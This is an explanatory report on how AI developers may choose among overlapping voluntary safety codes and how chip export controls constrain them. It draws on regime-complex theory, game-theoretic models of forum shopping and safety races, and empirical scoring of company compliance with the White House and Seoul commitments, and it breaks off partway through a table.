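# Do AI Developers Choose the Weakest Rules? Overlapping Safety Codes and Chip Export Controls

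## The overlapping rules that AI developers face

Companies that train large AI models face two kinds of rules, voluntary codes and export controls. A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that a company may sign or decline, with no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023, several governments and international bodies have written safety codes, often on the same subjects, and nobody has ranked one code above another. An export control is a law that requires suppliers to hold a licence before they send listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. For AI, the most important of these goods are advanced chips.

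Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, has signed voluntary safety commitments and is also affected by mandatory chip export controls. In May 2024 it joined OpenAI, Google and others in signing the commitments that the British and South Korean governments had announced at a summit in Seoul. That December it also signed a set from a Chinese industry association. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, citing national security, as InfoCom reported in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). These restrictions limit what American suppliers may send Zhipu, regardless of the commitments it signs.

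When several codes overlap like this, a developer could sign the least demanding one, take the credit and ignore the rest. Whether developers have a reason to do so probably depends on whether anyone outside the company checks compliance, whether the same companies and governments belong to several of the bodies, and whether a single staff runs the reporting for more than one code.

### Terms from the study of states

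Political scientists worked out most of the vocabulary before AI was a diplomatic subject, and they did it by watching governments.

A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none ranked above the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), in an article on plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders work from. Farming agreements, a biodiversity treaty and trade rules on patents all applied to the same seeds. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use hydrofluorocarbons as an example of the damage such overlap can do. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged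 their use as a replacement for ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments took decades to agree on a fix.

*Forum choice*, or forum shopping, means choosing the body, code or jurisdiction whose rules one will answer to. Intellectual property is the standard example. When the UN's trade and development conference tried to take up intellectual property in trade, developed states pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite protests from developing states. Cihon and colleagues report that the United States led most of the successful moves of this kind, so powerful actors benefit more from forum choice.

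When no existing forum suits them, dissatisfied states sometimes build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. In 2014 Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this *competitive regime creation*.

Campaigners against landmines did something similar. Tired of slow arms-control talks, they worked with sympathetic governments to take the ban to a new forum, which led to the Ottawa Treaty.

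The landmine campaigners changed forums to get a stricter rule, so actors do not always choose a forum for its weaker rules. States also move issues to powerless forums to placate voters at home. It is harder to say whether AI companies behave in either way. They choose what to sign and which meetings to attend, but they do not found treaty bodies. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms had sent people to an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. They thought it plausible that firms gain influence this way. This is weak evidence, and a firm can attend a meeting without accepting the rules made there.

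### Codes add up, chip controls do not

A developer can sign any combination of codes, and the commitments add up. With two codes it has four options (sign both, either one, or neither), and with five it has thirty-two. Suppose one code requires outside testing of a model before release and another requires only internal testing. A company that signs both has still promised outside testing. The lighter code matters only if the company signs it instead of the heavier one.

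Chip export controls bind the supplier, so a developer that cannot get a chip has no rule to decline. It can change its position only by changing where it computes, whose chips it uses or where it is based. It might rent time in a data centre abroad without receiving the chips (remote access), or buy from a supplier outside the controls. The market has already shifted towards such suppliers. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, stated in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger customer and programmer bases, according to InfoCom. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, the Chinese company Huawei showed a system that links many chips for training large models.

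It is therefore much easier for a company to decline to sign a code than to move a training run to different chips or another country. Declining hurts its reputation somewhat and perhaps loses it some goodwill with a regulator, but moving a training run takes money, contracts and engineering time.

The word "weaker" also needs splitting up, because people use it for three things:

- **Lighter text.** The commitments themselves require less, for instance internal testing where another code requires outside testing.
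- **Lighter checks.** The commitments may be just as demanding on paper, but nobody outside the company looks at whether it keeps them.
- **Lighter penalties.** An outsider may look and find a breach, and nothing much follows.

A strictly worded code with no inspections may cost a company less than a modest code with an auditor. Even the wording is hard to compare. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed eighty-four AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what those principles meant. Guey and colleagues take this finding as a warning.

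### Counting the institutions

For some years, nobody had a good count of the bodies involved in governing AI. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists had paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging structure of global rules.

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg have since built an inventory of more than a hundred institutions. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* tracks the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy from 2015 to 2024. These are, roughly, how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how much they overlap and whether any outranks the rest. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, the inventory showed that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly differentiated by function.

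The weak differentiation is the finding that matters most for forum choice, because a developer can use one body in place of another when they do similar jobs. If one body handled testing, another handled incident reports and a third handled chips, the developer would have little choice. And without a hierarchy, no one has the authority to tell a company which code comes first.

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied a smaller sample more closely, coding fifteen instruments and institutions from public documents. The variables included the entry rule and a score out of five for formal machinery, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear definition of membership. The table groups their results by entry rule.

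| Entry rule | Instruments, with score for formal machinery (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Open to any state | UNESCO ethics recommendation (3); UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel (3); China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (1); World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed (1) |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI (4); Council of Europe convention (4); G7 Hiroshima Process (3); International Network of AI Safety Institutes (3) |
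| Capability | OECD AI Principles (4) |
| Region | EU AI Act (5); African Union strategy (2); ASEAN guide (2) |
| Club | Bletchley summit (2); Seoul summit (2); BRICS statement (1) |

The four instruments that screen members for shared values average 3.5 points, and the four that admit any state average 2. With groups this small, the gap is only suggestive.

They also scored what each text emphasises, giving each theme 0, 0.5 or 1 and combining five of them:

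orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The Western-led instruments mostly have negative scores. The EU AI Act scores −2, the lowest the formula allows. The proposed Chinese-led organization and the BRICS statement score +2, and the UN's bodies score zero.

These scores do not rank the rules by strictness. The orientation index records which themes a text stresses, which is at best a rough indication of how much it requires on safety. A secretariat and a budget make inspections possible, but a body can have both and never inspect anyone. The coding does not measure penalties. A single team assigned the scores, without a formal test of whether other coders would agree.

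Both counts are also poor measures of how many sets of rules a developer can choose from. Most of these institutions have governments as members, so a developer has far fewer than a hundred options. Of the fifteen, the G7 process includes a code for organisations that develop advanced AI, companies signed commitments at the Seoul summit, and the EU AI Act binds companies directly.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

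The newest entry in the table, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has changed since Guey and colleagues coded it. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and in June 2026 it still had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). China was the first to ratify it, and its foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia has accepted the agreement by decree, and both the agreement and the decree take effect on 26 November 2026, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

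SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, and that any state may join. On the five-point scale above, a charter, a secretariat and a defined membership would raise WAICO's score from 1 to about 3.

Guey and colleagues had predicted that Waico's membership would lean towards developing countries, that it would have no political test for entry, and that it would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, the values-based group that mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. All three predictions look right so far. SESEC lists 37 members, mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU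 country was among the original signatories. China has since invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

This fits competitive regime creation fairly well, although Guey and colleagues thought a coordinating role for developing countries fitted the evidence better than outright rivalry. WAICO matters less to a company choosing among safety codes than the headlines suggest, because its stated priorities are training, technology exchange and support for the UN, and it has no safety code for developers to sign. That could change, since RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the harmonisation of technical standards among WAICO's functions. Standards written in Shanghai could in time give developers in member countries another set of rules to cite.

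WAICO has also become a place to object to chip controls. At its first summit, an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory access to computing power and AI models, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported. WAICO's members can object to the controls but cannot issue American export licences.

### One body or many

If overlapping rules let actors pick the ones they prefer, the obvious remedy is a single global body. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency to oversee superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea.

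Cihon and colleagues had weighed that sort of proposal three years earlier, using the record of other treaties. Their best evidence for centralisation is the WTO, whose rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. A central body also saves money, since governments and civil society groups do not have to send people to many separate meetings or file the same report repeatedly.

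However, big institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. This seems a serious objection to a central body for AI, because the technology moves so fast. A central body can also fail all at once, and it gives lobbyists a single target. But fragmentation can also favor large companies in lobbying, because they can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller parties cannot.

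Cihon and colleagues saw arguments for and against forum shopping and did not take a side. It can delay or dilute rules, and a well-designed central body might deter it. It can also break a deadlock, as it did for landmines. They recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps before anyone sets up a permanent central body, since a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

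Later writers have mostly accepted that AI governance will remain split among many institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, forecasts several institutions across several functional areas. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, goes further and argues that only networked, distributed cooperation can keep up with AI. The political case for strengthening the existing bodies is that the leading states compete over AI and disagree about what global rules are for, which makes a strong central institution unlikely.

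Much of this debate is about governments, and a central body would not solve the problem for companies. If its code were voluntary, a developer could still decline to sign. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which looser rules attract more participants but achieve less. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. An American-led climate partnership in the Asia-Pacific was looser still, with only non-binding commitments, yet some scholars credit it with helping because it reached countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

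A light safety code could do the same for AI if developers that would otherwise promise nothing sign it. It does harm when developers sign it instead of a stricter code.

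## When a company gains by choosing the weaker code

A developer that signs a safety code gets some credit for it from customers, governments and its own staff, which this section calls the badge. Signing is also a burden, because the developer must either do what the code requires or ignore it and risk getting caught. A small model of this tradeoff shows when a company would prefer the weaker code. The model is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Realistic numbers would have to come from industries where researchers have measured the effects of weak codes.

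payoff = badge − the smaller of (cost of complying) and (chance of detection × penalty)

A company caught breaching either code loses 10 in reputation and business. The strong code's badge is worth 10, and complying costs 6. The weak code's badge is worth 6, and complying costs 1 because the code requires less. For now, a company can sign only one code, and it gets 0 if it signs neither.

### Better checks can drive a company away

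Suppose outsiders would catch a breach of either code one time in five. Breaching the strong code costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, less than the 6 it costs to comply, so a company that signs the strong code and breaches it is left with 8. Under the weak code, complying costs 1 and a breach costs 2, so the company would comply and be left with 5. Because 8 is more than 5, the company signs the strong code and breaches it.

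Now the strong code's organisers hire auditors, which raises the chance of detection under that code to 0.8. The company would lose 8 by cheating, so it would rather comply and be left with 4. But the weak code still offers 5, so the company moves to that code instead.

The company leaves for the weak code once detection passes 0.5, because cheating on the strong code then yields less than the weak code does. Complying with the strong code yields more than cheating on it only at 0.6, and by then the company has gone. No amount of checking in the strong code alone will make this company comply with it. Auditing the weak code just as hard doesn't help either, because the company already complies with that one. Both approaches fail because the strong badge is worth only 4 more than the weak one, while complying with the strong code costs 5 more.

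The company did none of the safety work under the strong code, but it does a little after moving to the weak one. A government that counted signatures on the strong code would see the move as a setback, even though the company had never kept its promise.

### Four ways to keep the company in the strong code

The table keeps detection at 0.8 in the strong code and 0.2 in the weak one, and makes one change at a time.

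| Change | Payoff with the strong code | Payoff with the weak code alone | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Weak code |
| Audiences value the unchecked badge at 4, not 6 | 4 | 3 | Strong code |
| Leaving in sight of fellow members costs 2 | 4 | 3 | Strong code |
| One report serves both codes | 6, signing both | 5 | Both codes |
| Chip access worth 3 depends on the strong code | 7 | 5 | Strong code |

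The first remedy works only if customers and officials know which code has auditors, and care. Someone who sees two safety pledges on a company's website may well treat them as equal. The discount needn't be large, since the company will stay where it is if the weak badge is worth anything less than 5.

When the same companies belong to both bodies, fellow members can provide the second remedy because they will notice who has left. But this puts pressure only on companies that have already signed the strong code, since a newcomer can sign only the weak one without leaving anything. The pressure would probably also weaken if several members left together, because fewer would remain to disapprove.

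The third remedy is to let the company sign both codes. The joint badge is worth 12 instead of 16, because the second signature impresses many of the same people. With separate paperwork the joint cost is 6 + 1 = 7, which leaves 5, no better than the weak code alone. A shared secretariat, with one staff handling reporting for both codes, could accept a single report and cut the cost to 6. This assumes that the strong code's work covers everything in the weak code, and that the shared staff check as carefully as the strong code's own auditors did. If they caught only one breach in five, the company would sign both codes, ignore the strong one and keep 9.

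Chip access has a similar weakness. It gives a company a good reason to sign the strong code if the supplier withholds chips from companies that haven't signed and they can't buy equivalent chips elsewhere. But with detection back at 0.2, the company would sign, take the chips, breach the code and end up with 11, so it needs a separate reason to comply.

The company in the model has no rivals and doesn't care about safety for its own sake. The badge values are fixed, and the auditors need no incentive to do their job. Several published models drop some of these assumptions.

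### Why a good product can have a lenient judge

The company above chose the weak code because the strong one cost too much. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) gave a different reason for choosing a lenient certifier, one that applies most to the best products. They studied people who need an outsider's endorsement, such as the owner of a technology who wants an industry to adopt it as a standard. The owner picks a certifier, which examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. The working paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes the owner's basic trade-off. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users.

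Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the mathematics briefly. A technology is worth *a + b + c* to its users. Everyone knows *a*, its apparent quality. Only the certifier can find out *b*, its hidden quality. The last term, *c*, stands for concessions to users, such as cheap licences. The certifier endorses the technology when

(*a + b + c*) + *απ* ≥ 0

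where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* is the weight that the certifier puts on it. A certifier with a high *α* will endorse some technologies that users would be better off without. Users know this, so they adopt an endorsed technology only if it is worth having on average.

Suppose a technology's hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and its owner makes no concessions. If its apparent quality is −2, users need endorsed technologies to have an average hidden quality of at least 2. A certifier can meet that standard by rejecting everything below −6, which lets it approve 80% of technologies. If apparent quality is −6, the average must be at least 6, so the certifier has to reject everything below 2 and can approve only 40%. The owner of the better technology can therefore use a more lenient certifier and still convince users. Lerner and Tirole prove the general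 result that the stronger a technology looks, the friendlier the certifier its owner picks and the fewer concessions users get.

So a developer that signs a light code isn't necessarily hiding something. Its customers may already trust it, while an unknown competitor needs an auditor to be believed at all. This weakens the first remedy in the table, because audiences would probably discount an unchecked badge least when a famous company holds it, and famous companies train many of the most capable models.

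Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on a database of nearly 60 standards bodies. The bodies that leaned towards technology owners did ask them for fewer concessions, and technologies in more mature fields tended to go to these friendlier bodies. The link between friendliness and fewer concessions was much stronger where a body had many competitors in its field. Their explanation is that a friendly body with few rivals can ask for more, while a strict one may ask for less to attract strong technologies. An AI developer has only a few codes to choose from, so who runs a code may be a poor guide to how much it requires.

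They also found that bodies that required owners to license their patents for free were less likely to require them to disclose those patents. A body can be strict about one thing and lax about another, which makes it hard to rank codes from weak to strong.

In Lerner and Tirole's theory, a certifier judges a technology that already exists. The owner makes no promise that it could later break, so the theory doesn't cover inspections or penalties after the endorsement. The theory also assumes that the people harmed by a bad technology are the ones who chose to adopt it. But an AI model can hurt people who never bought it, and sceptical customers won't protect them. It would therefore be risky to apply to AI safety codes the theory's conclusion that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive.

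### Promises between rivals in a race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a rival. Two developers race for a large prize, and each either takes safety precautions in every round or skips them throughout. Precautions cost money and limit a developer to a speed of 1, while a developer that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that skipped precautions then has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it earned.

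In their simulations, the unsafe speed is 1.5, the prize is 100 per round of a safe race, precautions cost 1 per round, and the developers share a market worth 4 per round. With these values and a disaster risk of 0.6, their formula gives the following average payoff per round for a developer.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

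The developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and get about 31 each, when they could have had 51 each if both had taken precautions.

The outcome depends on the disaster risk. When the prize is large, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers who copy whoever is doing well settle on safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For a speed of 1.5, the two limits are about 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three zones:

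- **Below 0.33**, skipping precautions pays each developer, and the two earn more in total that way.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78**, each developer gains by skipping precautions although both would be better off safe. This is the conflict zone.
- **Above 0.78**, the risk is so high that developers choose safety without any outside pressure.

In an earlier paper on the same race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that punishing developers that skip precautions could help in the conflict zone but could also slow useful development in the low-risk zone. Early in a technology's life, regulators can't easily tell which zone they are in.

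The 2021 paper therefore lets two developers choose, before the race, whether to promise each other to be safe. The promise holds only if both agree. A developer that refuses may take risks openly without punishment. If one promises and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In the simulations, open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low. In the lower part of the conflict zone, developers that made the promise, kept it and punished cheats prevailed. At higher risks, developers were mostly safe without promising anything.

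Without punishment, the promise has no effect, because a cheat still earns 61 against an honest partner, where an honest developer would earn 51. A punishment that reduces the cheat's speed by 1 leaves it at 0.5. If retaliating slows the honest developer by only 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and stays ahead. If retaliating slows it by a full 1, it stops while the cheat continues, and Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when punishment was this inefficient. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, although a milder sanction had less effect in the conflict zone.

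This supports sanctions for voluntary codes, but developers are offered only one promise. A developer that dislikes it can refuse, but it can't sign an easier one and earn a badge for it. Cheating is also always detected, as if detection in the first model were set to 1. In the main version of the race, a developer that makes the promise drops its own precautions when the other side refuses, so the refuser doesn't gain an easy win over a safe opponent. A public safety code would hardly allow a signatory to drop its precautions this way. Han and colleagues report similar safety results when these developers stay safe regardless, so this difference may not matter much.

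### Who pays the inspectors

Inspectors may have too little incentive to catch companies that break safety rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in a *regulatory market*, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, who compete for customers. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets.

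This seems to encourage companies to hire the most lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably, though some might pay extra for a prestigious one. But they leave this choice out of their model, which assigns companies to regulators and predicts how hard the regulators will work.

A good regulator spends 1 more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator never catches any. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide how to behave, so some are safe only when a good regulator is watching.

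The government can pay regulators in two ways. A *bounty* rewards them for each unsafe company they catch. A *vigilant* payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, as in the paper's simulations, regulators earn the following.

| Companies are | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
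|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lax regulator earns more in every row, although the bounty looks efficient because the government pays only for results. A bigger bounty wouldn't change the last row, because companies behave well under a good regulator and leave it nothing to catch. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if the market didn't exist.

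The vigilant payment does better. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, good regulators earn more than lax ones, provided that the payment exceeds the extra cost of being good, which is 1. But if companies become safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so regulators slack off and unsafe companies return. The government must also be able to discover for itself what the regulators missed, which is hard if it hired them partly because it couldn't keep up with the technology.

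Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that inspects companies directly and catches just as many. Direct inspection removed all unsafe behaviour from the conflict zone, but it also slowed companies down in the low-risk zone. They count this as a serious loss, but whether it is one depends on who bears the harm. They suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. At that speed the conflict zone starts at a risk of 75%, so under the model a 50% risk of disaster is worth taking. This is only because the basic version adds up the companies' own payoffs and assumes nobody else suffers. When they added harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of getting AI sooner, the market did much more good, and with large enough harms over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

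They suggest that private regulators could enforce voluntary agreements as well as government targets. This would provide some of the detection assumed in the race model. But they assume that all companies face equally strict regulators, and they acknowledge that this fails if countries set different targets. A company that can choose its country could then also choose its regulator.

### Bodies that divide up the work

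In 2014 the political scientists Gehring and Faude argued that overlapping bodies tend to divide up the work rather than remain rivals. Henning and Pratt (2021) summarise the theory in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*. Each government wants the rules that suit it best, but it also wants the bodies to produce results, and conflict between them makes that harder. A government that belongs to two overlapping bodies is affected by the damage to both, so it has a reason to let each specialise, even if it would have preferred one of them to win.

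In The Governance Post, Faude gave the example of three organisations that dealt with patents on medicines: the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the WTO. The WHO came to specialise in research, including reports on how the WTO's patent rules affected public health. The WTO adopted a declaration that put public health ahead of patent protection. WIPO helped poorer countries write national rules that complied with the WTO's.

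Such specialisation makes forum shopping harder, and so does a clear hierarchy. Henning and Pratt therefore expect the most forum shopping in fields with little of either, such as AI governance. They see relatively little in international financial regulation, where separate bodies handle banking, securities and accounting, and a Financial Stability Board mediates between them.

It is less clear that AI bodies will divide the work among themselves without intervention. *Ordering global governance complexes* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) traces civil aviation from 1910 to 2010 and finds that governments often imposed order by merging bodies, closing them or rewriting their mandates. The order tended to last only until the next shock, such as a new technology. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn, 2025) analyses 77 conflicts between the rules of overlapping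 institutions. It argues that governments tend to settle accidental conflicts cooperatively, but that conflicts someone created for political advantage are more likely to end in fragmentation. If a government founds a body to challenge another, the two are therefore less likely to divide the work cooperatively.

The theory is also about governments, whose interests differ somewhat from those of companies. A developer that has signed several codes has to file duplicate reports, so it might well support a shared secretariat. But a developer that wants lighter rules benefits from having two similar codes to choose between. It has little reason to help the organisers divide the work, so that help would have to come from the governments behind the codes.

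## What companies did after signing the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight safety commitments, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were among both the sixteen White House signatories and the first sixteen companies to sign in Seoul.

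Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept either set of commitments. Outside researchers later did some of this checking from public documents, and their findings give a fair idea of how developers behave when codes overlap and nobody enforces them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on each commitment.

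| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Guard unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
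| Watermarking | Mark audio and images so that people can tell AI made them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support uses such as cancer detection, and teach people about AI | 35% |

The first seven signers promised this only for models more powerful than any then available. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed that version without ever building a model it covered. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signer's own best model. Apple signed last, in July 2024.

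The White House document was three pages long and gave no test for whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

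The watermarking score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points anyway. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored worst on model-weight security, averaging 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The whole gap comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets none of the three security points in the lower figure and all three in the higher one. Wang and colleagues doubt that this commitment makes sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

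Companies scored best on commitments they had other reasons to keep. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. This roughly matches the model in the previous section, which predicts that companies will keep the promises that burden them least when violations are unlikely to be detected. But the scores measure published evidence, and some companies may have done more than they published.

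### Why a missing disclosure doesn't prove a breach

A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers searched and found no adequate public evidence, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly.

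Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government. But at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scoring also took some judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

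These scores therefore measure compliance poorly, but they are better at showing what an outsider could have found out. This matters for the choice between codes because a careful company gains no advantage if customers can't tell it from a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future codes require a public report, for instance six months after signing, on what each company did and what it changed as a result.

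### Whether belonging to several bodies helped

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for developers of the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. This seems at first to be good evidence that overlapping memberships make companies more likely to keep their commitments.

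Sorting the same scores by the other bodies each company had joined gives a less encouraging picture.

| Companies that signed the White House commitments | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members, all of which also signed in Seoul | 6 | 74% |
| Other companies among the first signers in Seoul | 3 | 44% |
| Companies in neither group | 7 | 39% |

Among companies outside the Forum, those that signed a second code scored only 5 points more than those that didn't. With three companies in one group and seven in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. If overlap had an effect, it came through the Forum rather than through signing more codes.

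Part of the Forum members' advantage comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave one point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and awarded it largely for Forum membership. Removing that indicator narrows the gap between members and everyone else from 34 points to 32. Removing a related indicator, on sharing information with other companies, narrows it to 30. These indicators therefore don't explain most of the gap.

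Early signing is one possible explanation. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. But six of the first seven are the Forum members, so the effects of early signing and Forum membership are almost impossible to separate. The exception is Inflection, a chatbot developer that signed in the first round, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. Its low score seems to favour Forum membership as the explanation. However, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, which could alone explain why the company published little about safety that year.

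A company's type of business seems to matter more than its size. Nvidia, IBM and Apple are all huge, but they scored 50%, 53% and 13%. Every Forum member trains large general-purpose models, the main subject of the commitments, while Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir mostly sell other things. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

The Forum may still have helped a little. It published technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to meet, which is part of what a shared secretariat would do. Anthropic did something similar for itself by publishing a web page that lists its promises under several codes and shows where the same work addresses overlapping ones. But Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data can't show whether Amazon and Meta improved after joining. Selection explains the pattern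 at least as well as any effect of overlap does.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier for outsiders to check. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework, meaning its own policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

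Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at first and four joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. All six Forum members had done so, but only six of the other fourteen signatories had. Signatories had promised to publish a framework, so a missing one is much better evidence of a breach than a missing document was under the White House commitments. Frameworks published since then are weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because Californian law now requires large developers to publish one and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for one.

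Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI also graded the twelve frameworks. They took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and checked whether each framework contained matching commitments. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may naturally fall short of industries with decades of practice. Comparing AI companies' commitments with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

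| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
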